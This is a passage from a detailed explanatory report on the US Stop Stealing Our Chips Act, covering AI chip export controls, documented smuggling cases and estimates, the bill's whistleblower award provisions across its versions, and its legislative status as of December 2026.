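# The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act: whistleblower rewards for reporting AI chip export violations

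## What problem is the bill meant to solve?

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is a bill before the US Congress that would pay people who report violations of US export controls 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects as a result. Senators Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota) and Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia) introduced it in April 2025, mainly to stop the smuggling of AI chips into China. The Senate passed an amended version in May 2026, but as of early December 2026 the bill is not law.

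Here, an AI chip means a processor, such as one of Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units), that companies use to train or run large AI models. The sponsors' argument starts from a claim Sen. Mark Warner made in his office's *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025): "too often, violations of these laws go unreported and undetected".

### What the rules forbid

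The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules for civilian goods with military uses, decides on license applications and investigates violations. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the bill would amend. Its detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), set out which items need a license, for which destinations and for which users. Even after a controlled chip has left the United States, sending it on to another foreign country (a "reexport") or handing it to a new owner within the same country can require a license.

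The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 it also began to require a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. The government lifted that restriction in July 2025. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a BIS rule in force since January 15, 2026, loosened the limits on stronger chips as well. It covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. Exporters still need a license to ship these to China, but BIS now reviews each application case by case instead of starting from a presumption of denial. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (a measure of computing speed) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must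 certify that it will ship no more than half as much to China and Macau as to US customers, and that the exports will not delay US orders. An independent US laboratory must test samples before the chips leave the country.

Chips above the line, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, remain under the presumption of denial. So does an H200 shipped to China through a third country, so the usual smuggling route is still illegal even for a chip that BIS might have licensed directly. The legal channel is now substantial. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000.

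A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. They also need one if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had treated renting out chips in this way as outside the EAR since a 2009 opinion, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

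### Why chips

These rules rest on the idea that a government can influence who develops advanced AI by controlling or monitoring the computing hardware needed to build it. AI policy researchers call this compute governance. Chips are physical, which makes them easier to control than algorithms or trained models, which can cross a border as files. Chips can also be counted, and the research organization Epoch AI estimates quarterly shipments and uses customs records to work out national shares. Few firms make them. Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates most of the advanced ones. The quantities are also large enough to be noticeable, at least in principle. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025) that xAI trained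 its Grok 3 model on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s worth about $2.5 billion.

Chinese developers have had good reason to want export-controlled US chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says that China has difficulty manufacturing chips at scale and that the software for Chinese chips is unstable.

One objection to chip export controls, which bears directly on the bill, is that chips are hard to track after they leave the factory, even though they are easy to count there. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts chips with the machines that make them. Chipmaking equipment is heavy, sells in small lots and needs experts to install it, while chips are made by the millions and fit in a suitcase.

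### How a diversion works

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a destination or user that the rules or its license do not allow. It usually begins with a buyer that has no visible link to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes a Tampa case in which prosecutors allege that the buyer of record was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real-estate deal.

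The buyer, or a reseller in a third country, then names an end user to the supplier, typically in Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said that neither destination required a license at the time, so the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States. The false statement about the end user makes a forbidden sale look like one that BIS doesn't have to review. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that US authorities arrested a California technology executive in October 2026 for allegedly routing $300 million of Nvidia servers through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork.

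In the last step, reexport, somebody repacks the goods and sends them on to China without a license. Chip sellers have told reporters that they relabel shipments as tea or toys. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied the label of a nonexistent brand, SANDKYAN. Once the chips are in China, selling them breaks no Chinese law, and vendors advertise openly.

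In a larger-scale variant, the front is a real cloud company in a third country. It buys directly from server builders, keeps some of the chips and sends the rest to China. The company has a working data center to show visitors.

### The Super Micro case

The best-documented large prosecution concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company. According to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026), prosecutors charged three people linked to the firm in March 2026 with plotting to send US AI hardware to China illegally. They allege that the scheme began around October 2023 and involved hardware worth about $2.5 billion. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder; Steven Chang, formerly general manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor and broker.

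The orders went through a pass-through buyer that the indictment calls Company-1. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to roughly 80,000 chips. The indictment alleges that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China, including $510 million of servers that arrived in April and May 2025.

The inspections are the part of the case most relevant to whistleblowing. According to EconoTimes, Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that these were nonworking dummies and that the real machines were already in China. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others were allegedly recorded using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions. Allen's *Written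 Testimony* to a House committee in 2025 cited earlier reporting of this trick, from December 2024, that smugglers were copying serial numbers from servers they had already sent to China and sticking them on other machines.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, and awaits sentencing in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors say Chang remains at large in Taiwan. The charges against both remain allegations. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the case.

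### How many chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the available estimates come from models built on news reports and court papers. The usual starting point is *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each unknown, such as how many front companies there are and how much each one orders, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

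Epoch AI's estimate from April 2026 is newer and higher. It covers everything through the end of 2025 and uses "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts each chip's computing power into a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI came at the total from two sides:

- On the diversion side, it added up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that sum for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had caught, on the assumption that about a quarter had come to light (90 percent range: 10 to 80 percent). The median result was about 530,000.
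- On the resale side, it multiplied the number of vendors in China by the volume each one handles, and got a median of about 700,000.

The blended estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain. Two cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company named Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the documented total, and the Megaspeed figure is inferred from the gap between the 136,000 GPUs it imported and the 86,000 or so that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI also based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured one for chips. The rough agreement with CNAS is only weak confirmation, because the resale model reuses CNAS's assumptions about vendors. Customs statistics offer a more independent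 check. In a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, but the location and size of this gap are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range would be nearly three times the size of the cluster that trained Grok 3.

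### Why BIS misses it

Grunewald reported that in June 2025 a single export control officer handled investigations and inspections across all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which much of this trade runs. BIS's total budget was $191 million, and the White House had asked for $313 million for fiscal year 2026. By CNAS's count, about $55 million a year goes to enforcement, an amount that had shrunk in real terms even as BIS took on the chip controls and new restrictions on Russia. CNAS estimated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than twice the enforcement budget in profit. Another CNAS piece (2025) adds that the bureau needs more secure facilities, more classified workstations and more help from the intelligence agencies.

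With so few officers, BIS relies on exporters to check their customers and report problems, but the law gives exporters only a weak incentive to do so. They face criminal penalties only for willful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that the company knew about the violation. A firm that asks its customers few questions therefore has little to report and is unlikely to be penalized.

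Missing information is only part of the problem, though. The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no public charges as of December 1, 2026. It also summarizes a New York Times account, based on unnamed officials, in which Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Whatever the explanation, investigators had suspicions early in this case, and a reward for tips would not have supplied what was lacking.

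### The chip that TechInsights found

The TSMC–Huawei case fits the sponsors' argument better. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had been on a US restricted list since 2019. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Huawei used a shell entity to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. No government agency noticed. TechInsights, a private research firm, examined a Huawei Ascend processor and concluded that TSMC appeared to have made it. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the matter to US authorities in October 2024.

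By then, Grunewald writes, millions of chips had gone to China, reportedly enough for Huawei to build more than 1 million of its Ascend 910C processors. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries (contract chipmakers such as TSMC) to presume that an advanced chip needs a license unless they have done certain checks on the customer. The rule may stop the next shell company, but this violation was discovered only because an outside firm happened to look inside the finished product.

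### What insiders can see

A government inspector typically sees documents and sometimes a row of machines with serial numbers on them. The Super Micro indictment describes people preparing both for an inspector's visit. The potential whistleblowers Grunewald lists are present between inspections: employees of exporters, server makers and distributors, and of resellers and data center operators in the countries where chips change hands. A warehouse worker knows which labels came off the crates, and a salesperson may know that the customer on the form is not the one negotiating the price. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that Company-1 lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. No shipping document would have recorded that, but anyone who worked in its data centers could have seen it.

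## How would a tip become a reward?

The bill would add a new section, 1761A, to ECRA and put the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees BIS, in charge of a reward program. A person would send the Secretary information about a violation, and the Secretary would have 60 days to decide whether it is credible. A credible report would lead to a formal investigation. If the case ends in a fine, the person can receive the 10 to 30 percent share as an award. A new Treasury account, the Export Compliance Accountability Fund (the Fund), would hold fines from these cases and pay the awards.

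The program covers any violation of ECRA's export control provisions, or of a rule, order or license issued under them. A tip about chipmaking equipment or aircraft parts would count just as much as one about chips, even though the bill's title mentions only chips and its findings single out "leading-edge artificial intelligence chips".

### The versions of the bill

The bill's original wording is in the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). In May 2026 the Senate replaced all of it with a substitute from Rounds, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full. The result, called the Senate-passed text here, is the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. In June Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, submitted a longer version for the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. That version, called the House text here, is the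 U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Introduced bill | Senate-passed text | House text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program must start within | 120 days | 120 days | 180 days |
| Lists that disqualify a person | Treasury sanctions list | Treasury sanctions list, Denied Persons List, Entity List | Treasury sanctions list, Denied Persons List |
| Deadline for an investigation | 180 days, unless particularly complex | "Reasonable amount of time" | "Reasonable amount of time" |
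| Updates to the whistleblower | Every 30 days | Every 90 days | Within 60 days, then every 180 |
| Tip under penalty of perjury | Not required | Required for an award | Not required |
| Award | Secretary "may" pay | Secretary "may" pay | Secretary "shall" pay if the fine exceeds $1 million |
| Related cases brought by other agencies | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, at the Secretary's discretion |
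| Violations before enactment | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Covered, if the tip comes after enactment |
| People who report only to their employer | No express protection | No express protection | Protected |
| Employers impeding reports to Commerce | No ban | No ban | Banned |
| Money the Fund keeps at year's end | None | Estimated outstanding awards | At least $100 million |

The House text grew out of Kean's bill, H.R. 6322, posted as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The two are similar, but H.R. 6322 as posted starts the program in 120 days, excludes people on the Entity List and has no clause letting the Secretary write rules for the program. A committee approved H.R. 6322 with an amendment in April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) lists the amendment but does not describe it, so the June wording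 may differ from what the committee approved.

### Who can report

Any individual can submit a tip, including someone who is not a US citizen, and two or more people can submit one jointly. That opens the program to the warehouse workers and data center staff in Southeast Asia who may see a diversion happen.

The definition covers only individuals, so companies do not qualify. In the TSMC–Huawei case, TechInsights could not have claimed an award as a firm. Its analysts perhaps could have, if they had gone to the Commerce Department themselves instead of leaving TSMC to report the matter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, supports the program and uses this case to show how large an award could be. According to its *Issue Brief*, TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, and a 30 percent award would be $300 million.

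All three versions exclude federal employees acting within their duties and anyone on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list from being whistleblowers. The Senate-passed text also excludes anyone on BIS's Denied Persons List, which covers people who have lost their export privileges, or its Entity List, which covers foreign parties that need a license to receive specified US goods. On a plain reading, the list exclusions apply only to people who are themselves listed. A Huawei engineer who is not on a list could still qualify as a whistleblower, even though Huawei is on the Entity List.

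### What counts as original information

A tip can earn an award only if it contains "original information", which has to pass four tests:

- It comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.
- The Secretary does not already know it from another source.
- It does not come exclusively from the news media, a court or administrative hearing, or a government report, audit or investigation, unless the whistleblower was the source of the allegation there.
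- The whistleblower provides it voluntarily, before any official asks for it.

Because "analysis" counts, a tipster does not have to be an insider. Someone who compared customs records with corporate filings and worked out that a reseller was a front could qualify, even if all the documents were public.

The second test could disqualify people who act responsibly by telling their employer first. Suppose an employee tells her manager about a diversion, and the company reports it to BIS before she does. Under the Senate-passed text, the employee seems to lose her claim because the Secretary already knows about the diversion from another source. The House text makes an exception where the whistleblower is the original source of the Secretary's information.

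### From filing to investigation

The Secretary would have 120 days after enactment to open a secure online portal or adapt an existing one. People could file anonymously, including through a lawyer, though the Secretary could require their name before paying an award. Under the Senate-passed text, a tip could earn an award only if it was submitted under penalty of perjury. The text has no procedure for anonymous sources to swear to their tips, though the natural one would be for a lawyer to hold a signed declaration.

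The Secretary must decide within 60 days of receiving a report whether it is credible, and must open a formal investigation if it is. This is demanding for a bureau with so few officers. The introduced bill also set a 180-day deadline for most investigations. Both later versions require only "urgency" and a reasonable time, which suits smuggling cases that span several countries but gives the whistleblower no deadline to hold BIS to.

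A whistleblower may learn almost nothing from the updates sent every 90 days. The Secretary can leave out anything that could compromise an investigation, and under the Senate-passed text that includes whether a specific investigation exists.

The Secretary may bar people who have filed multiple reports that were not credible. No version of the bill sets up an appeal process for people if the Secretary rejects their tip or refuses them an award, although general administrative law might allow them to challenge the decision in court.

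### Compliance staff and auditors

Some of the people best placed to notice a violation cannot normally collect an award. The bar applies to information that a person obtained through one of these roles:

- officer, director, trustee or partner of an entity that handles the violator's internal processes for legal violations;
- employee of an entity that conducts compliance work or internal audits for the violator;
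- employee of a public accounting firm, working on an engagement that federal securities laws require (the House text broadens this to any federal law).

The bar also covers information that anyone obtained by breaking federal or state criminal law. The barred roles include "an entity that conducts compliance or internal audits for" a company, which sounds like an outside contractor. It is unclear whether the phrase also covers the company's own compliance department. People in these roles can still report, and they still count as whistleblowers under the retaliation rules.

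The bar does not apply in three situations. The first is that the whistleblower reasonably believed disclosure was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". This test fits export controls poorly, because the main harm is to national security and the exporter may be making a good profit. The second is that the whistleblower reasonably believed the company was obstructing an investigation. The third is that at least 120 days have passed since the whistleblower took the information to a supervisor, the audit committee, or the chief legal or compliance officer.

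The Super Micro case shows how the 120-day rule and the obstruction exception might work. Suppose a member of the company's compliance team had suspected that the servers the team counted in August 2025 were dummies, and had told a supervisor at the end of that month. The 120 days would have run until late December, the month of the alleged sticker swap. If the team member had learned of the stickers, the obstruction exception would probably have applied immediately.

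IAPS points out that the exceptions may be too broad in another way, because they also lift the bar on information obtained through crime. Under a literal reading, someone who broke into a company's files could become eligible for an award by showing a supervisor what they found and waiting 120 days.

### The fine and the award

The size of an award depends first on the fines ECRA allows. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. Criminal penalties can include 20 years in prison, but the criminal fine is capped at $1 million per violation. So a big award for reporting a large diversion would have to come mainly from a civil fine.

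The award is always 10 to 30 percent of what the government has collected. An exporter that illegally sells $25 million of servers faces a maximum civil fine of $50 million. If the government imposes that fine and collects all of it, the award is between $5 million and $15 million. If it collects only $20 million, perhaps because the exporter has moved its money abroad or gone bankrupt, the award is between $2 million and $6 million.

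The size of an award within the range depends on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. The House text adds any other factor the Secretary considers relevant. Joint filers split an award equally under the Senate-passed text, while the House text lets the Secretary decide the split.

On an $800,000 fine, the Senate-passed text would let the Secretary pay a whistleblower $80,000 to $240,000. Like the introduced bill, it uses "may", so a whistleblower who meets every condition still has no clear right to any money. The House text replaces "may" with "shall", but only for fines above $1 million. It has no clause providing for awards on smaller fines, so this whistleblower would apparently get nothing. ECRA also caps the fine for a single criminal violation at $1 million, so such a fine could not exceed the House threshold on its own.

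The House text covers more than the Senate-passed text. It includes "related actions", which are cases that other parts of the US government bring based on the same tip. It also expressly covers violations from before the bill becomes law. The Senate-passed text doesn't mention these earlier violations, but its award clause depends on a tip leading to a fine and sets no date for the violation, so it may well cover them too.

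### When the government seizes goods instead

Suppose a tip leads agents to a US warehouse, where they seize the same $25 million of servers before they ship. The owner turns out to be a shell company that disappears, and nobody pays a fine. This is the best possible result for export control, because the chips never reach China.

A whistleblower whose tip led to a forfeiture but no fine would probably receive nothing. The Senate-passed text says the program's purpose is to reward information that leads to fines or to the forfeiture of property under section 1761(j) of ECRA. But the clause that authorizes awards mentions only fines and calculates the award as a share of the fine. The introduced bill did not mention forfeiture, so the drafters seem to have added it to the purpose without updating the award clause. The House text has a similar gap. It refers to forfeitures that bring "net proceeds"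 to the Fund, but its deposit clause covers only fines.

Neither version's purpose clause mentions section 1760(d) of ECRA, which covers criminal forfeiture, and this omission could matter a good deal in smuggling cases. Under that section, a person convicted of violating a control must forfeit the goods, any property used in the crime and the gross proceeds. In a large prosecution, these could be worth far more than a fine capped at $1 million per violation.

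### Protection from retaliation

An employer may not fire, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against a whistleblower for lawfully reporting a violation or helping an investigation. Someone who knowingly reports false information loses this protection. A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue in federal district court. One who wins gets the job back with the same seniority and receives twice the back pay owed, plus interest and legal costs. The suit must come within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of when the employee knew or should have known the relevant facts, but no more than ten years after the retaliation.

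Who counts as a whistleblower at the moment of retaliation is less clear. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A real estate company had fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reward program on which the bill is modeled. The Court ruled unanimously against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so before he was fired.

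The Senate-passed text has the same structure. It defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the Secretary, then forbids retaliation against "a whistleblower" for several acts, including reporting violations to the employer. An employee could argue that including internal reports would be pointless unless the bill protected people who report only to their employer. The employer could answer that the provision still protects people who report both internally and to Commerce, and *Digital Realty* supports the employer's reading.

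This would be hardest on compliance staff. They may have to report internally and wait 120 days to qualify for an award, and could be unprotected during that time. The House text removes the doubt by protecting people who report internally, whether or not they have contacted the Secretary.

The House text also bars employers from impeding anyone's communication with the Commerce Department about a possible violation. A confidentiality agreement that forbade such contact would probably break this rule. However, the right to sue covers only "discharge or other discrimination", so a worker might have no remedy if the company only warned them to keep quiet.

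No version of the bill makes clear whether the retaliation rules apply to employers outside the United States. US courts generally presume that federal laws do not apply abroad unless Congress says so. A data center technician in Malaysia could therefore be eligible for an award but have no legal claim against an employer that fired her for reporting.

### Confidentiality

Commerce Department staff may not disclose information that could reasonably be expected to reveal a whistleblower's identity, and the public cannot obtain it through a freedom of information request. However, the government may have to identify the whistleblower to a defendant in a public proceeding, and the Attorney General can show the evidence to a grand jury or share it with potential witnesses and defendants in a criminal investigation.

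The Secretary can also share the information with other agencies, including foreign law enforcement. US agencies must keep it confidential under the same rules, but the Secretary decides what assurances of confidentiality are appropriate for foreign agencies. A source who lives in Singapore or Malaysia has reason to worry about cooperation with that country's government, even though it may be essential to the case.

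### Where the money goes

Civil fines for export violations currently go to the Treasury, according to IAPS. But under the U.S. Code's *Crime Victims Fund* section, nearly all fines from federal convictions go into an account that pays for services and compensation for crime victims. Money from agreements to defer or drop a prosecution also goes there if it would otherwise have gone to the Treasury's general fund. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for another chip bill, is consistent with this but less detailed. It records export penalties as government revenue, a portion of which agencies can spend without further appropriation.

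In cases that "depend on" a whistleblower's information or began because of it, the bill would redirect the whole fine the Secretary collects into the Fund. If the Secretary collected a $50 million fine in full, at least $35 million would remain after the award. BIS could use that money to review and investigate tips, train staff and maintain the portal. Once it had paid all outstanding awards, it could also use the money for export enforcement generally. IAPS recommends removing this last use because it would give BIS a financial reason to seek larger penalties.

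The Senate-passed text leaves unclear whether criminal fines would also go into the Fund. One clause excludes from the Fund any money due to the Crime Victims Fund. Another amends the Crime Victims Fund law to exclude fines due to the new Fund. The clauses are circular because each excludes money due to the other fund. The introduced bill had only the second clause, so the Senate seems to have added the first to protect victims' money without deleting the provision that took it away.

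Criminal fines would most likely keep going where they go now, because the Fund receives only what the Secretary collects in actions "brought by the Secretary", and the Justice Department brings criminal cases. IAPS also thinks the Fund may receive only BIS's civil penalties. The House text avoids the conflict by leaving out both clauses and stating that nothing in it reduces the money owed to the Crime Victims Fund or to a similar fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism. A whistleblower might still earn an award on a criminal fine, since the award clause covers any fine under ECRA's export control provisions, but the money would have to come from other cases.

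The Fund would also start empty. IAPS estimates that it might take one or two years to build up enough money to staff and launch the program, and notes that total export penalties, civil and criminal, have had a median of $29 million a year since fiscal year 2011. Most of that money would not reach the Fund at first, because only fines from whistleblower cases would count. Even if the Fund received the full median amount each year and paid nothing out, it would take more than three years to reach the $100 million that the House text lets it keep. The Senate-passed text requires BIS to cover the early costs from its existing budget, but the House text requires BIS to pay only for publicizing the program.

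## Who supports the bill, and where does it stand in Congress?

As of December 5, 2026, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act has passed the Senate but not the House. It has supporters in both parties, and no company or trade association appears to have publicly opposed it. The House has until this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, to pass it. Chip legislation is most likely to pass before then as part of the annual defense bill. News reports list three other chip bills that should be included, but not this one.

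### From introduction to Senate passage

Rounds and Warner introduced S. 1473 on April 10, 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, where it stayed for more than a year.

In the meantime, the Senate Appropriations Committee, which writes spending bills, approved a softer amendment from Rounds and Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, on July 10, 2025. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, the amendment "encouraged" BIS to create a reward program for tips about illegal chip exports. It also asked the Commerce Department to report on who would be eligible, how BIS would decide on rewards and how it would protect whistleblowers' identities. The vote showed that a second committee liked the idea, but the amendment did not require BIS to act.

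Kean and Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House companion, H.R. 6322, on November 28, 2025. A companion bill lets both chambers work on a proposal at the same time, but they must pass the same bill in identical words for it to become law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up H.R. 6322 on April 22, 2026, and voted 43–1 to report it favorably, which means recommending it to the full House. The recommendation does not schedule a vote, and the full House has not voted on the bill.

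FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) describes two other bills from that session that would affect the reward program if they became law. One would raise the maximum civil fine from two to four times the value of the transaction. For an illegal $25 million sale, that would raise the largest possible whistleblower award from $15 million to $30 million. The other would give the government ten years instead of five to bring a case, which would help when a whistleblower comes forward late. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that it approved each bill 44–0.

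The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on May 20, 2026. According to the Congressional Record, John Barrasso, a Wyoming Republican, asked to take the bill out of the Banking Committee, replace its text with Rounds's substitute and pass it, and nobody objected. A single senator can block such a request, so party leaders normally check with their members beforehand. Because there was no roll call, the bill's passage shows only that no senator cared enough to stop it, not that all 100 support it.

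### Waiting in the House

The House received S. 1473 on May 21 and has held it "at the desk" since then, according to Congress Docket. This means the House has not sent the bill to a committee. House leaders can keep a Senate bill there when they may want to bring it straight to a vote or have not decided what to do with it.

The simplest way to enact the program would be for the House to pass S. 1473 unchanged, which would send it to the president. House leaders could bring it up under suspension of the rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority. A bill that won 43 of 44 votes in committee could probably get two-thirds of the House. The main obstacle may be that the House has its own version, with stronger rights for whistleblowers. If House members insisted on that wording, the Senate would have to vote again.

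### The defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often try to attach bills to it that might not get their own vote. In June 2026, Kean submitted the whistleblower program as an amendment to the House version, H.R. 8800.

Kean's whistleblower amendment never reached the floor. The House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments printed in its report. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists all 320, and none would create a whistleblower program. The only one Kean led funds research on counter-drone technology for the Army. The House passed its defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*.

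The omission isn't strong evidence that House leaders dislike the program, because the 320 amendments also leave out the three more prominent chip bills, which have since made progress in the Senate. Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report that the Indiana Republican reposted, reported in July that all three would be in the Senate's "manager's amendment", a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree on in advance. It did not mention the whistleblower bill. Senate Democrats were blocking debate on the defense bill at the time because of its cost and the war with Iran.

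When the House and Senate have different defense bills, their negotiators write a compromise and both chambers vote on it. The negotiators can add measures that neither chamber has adopted, so the whistleblower program could still be included. The decisive talks took place in late November and early December, after a controversy over Nvidia increased pressure for chip legislation. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

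Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and that congressional leaders could release the final text within days. The article does not mention the whistleblower program. The program could still be in the text, because a defense bill runs to well over a thousand pages and contains many provisions that reporters don't list, but there is no public evidence that it is.

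### The three bills in the deal

The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, such as those made by the Dutch company ASML, and would give US allies 150 days to align their export controls with American ones.

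The Chip Security Act is the closest bill in purpose to the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, since both are meant to help the government find chips that smugglers have diverted. The Chip Security Act relies on monitoring by companies, while the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on whistleblowers and would not ban any sale, add any requirement to a chip or put pressure on an ally.

The whistleblower bill did better in committee than two of the bills that have overtaken it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act 36–8. It approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2, with one member voting present, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). But senators led by Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Elizabeth Warren campaigned for months for the three bills in the deal, while the whistleblower bill has had broad support but less campaigning behind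 it.

### If time runs out

A bill dies if it has not passed both chambers by the end of the two-year Congress. If that happens to S. 1473 in January, the Senate's passage of it will no longer count, and someone would have to introduce the program again under a new number for both chambers to consider. The sponsors could reuse the text, and the lack of objections in May suggests that the Senate might pass it quickly a second time.

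### The supporters and their reasons

Senator Mike Rounds said in *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a statement issued after the Senate vote, that rewarding people who come forward with credible information would strengthen BIS's enforcement. The statement cites reporting that at least eight Chinese smuggling networks had each made deals worth more than $100 million. It also notes that the program needs no new appropriation, which probably makes it more acceptable to fiscal conservatives. Warner said that BIS needs "stronger tools to detect and prevent these violations".

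The House sponsors gave their reasons in Representative Tom Kean, Jr.'s *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips* (2025). Kean hopes that tips will let the government prevent some violations. Johnson also wants to protect the supply chains of chip companies in her district, which includes the headquarters of Texas Instruments.

Both leaders of the House Select Committee on China were early cosponsors of the bill. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, called AI "the defining technology of the new Cold War" and said that people who witness smuggling deserve protection from retaliation. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, said that a whistleblower program would "surface the facts we too often miss". Two other early cosponsors were Lisa McClain of Michigan, who chairs the House Republican Conference, and Josh Harder, a California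 Democrat. McClain spoke of holding "bad actors accountable", and Harder spoke of keeping a technological lead that had taken decades to build.

Outside Congress, the bill's backers are mainly policy groups that favor tighter chip controls:

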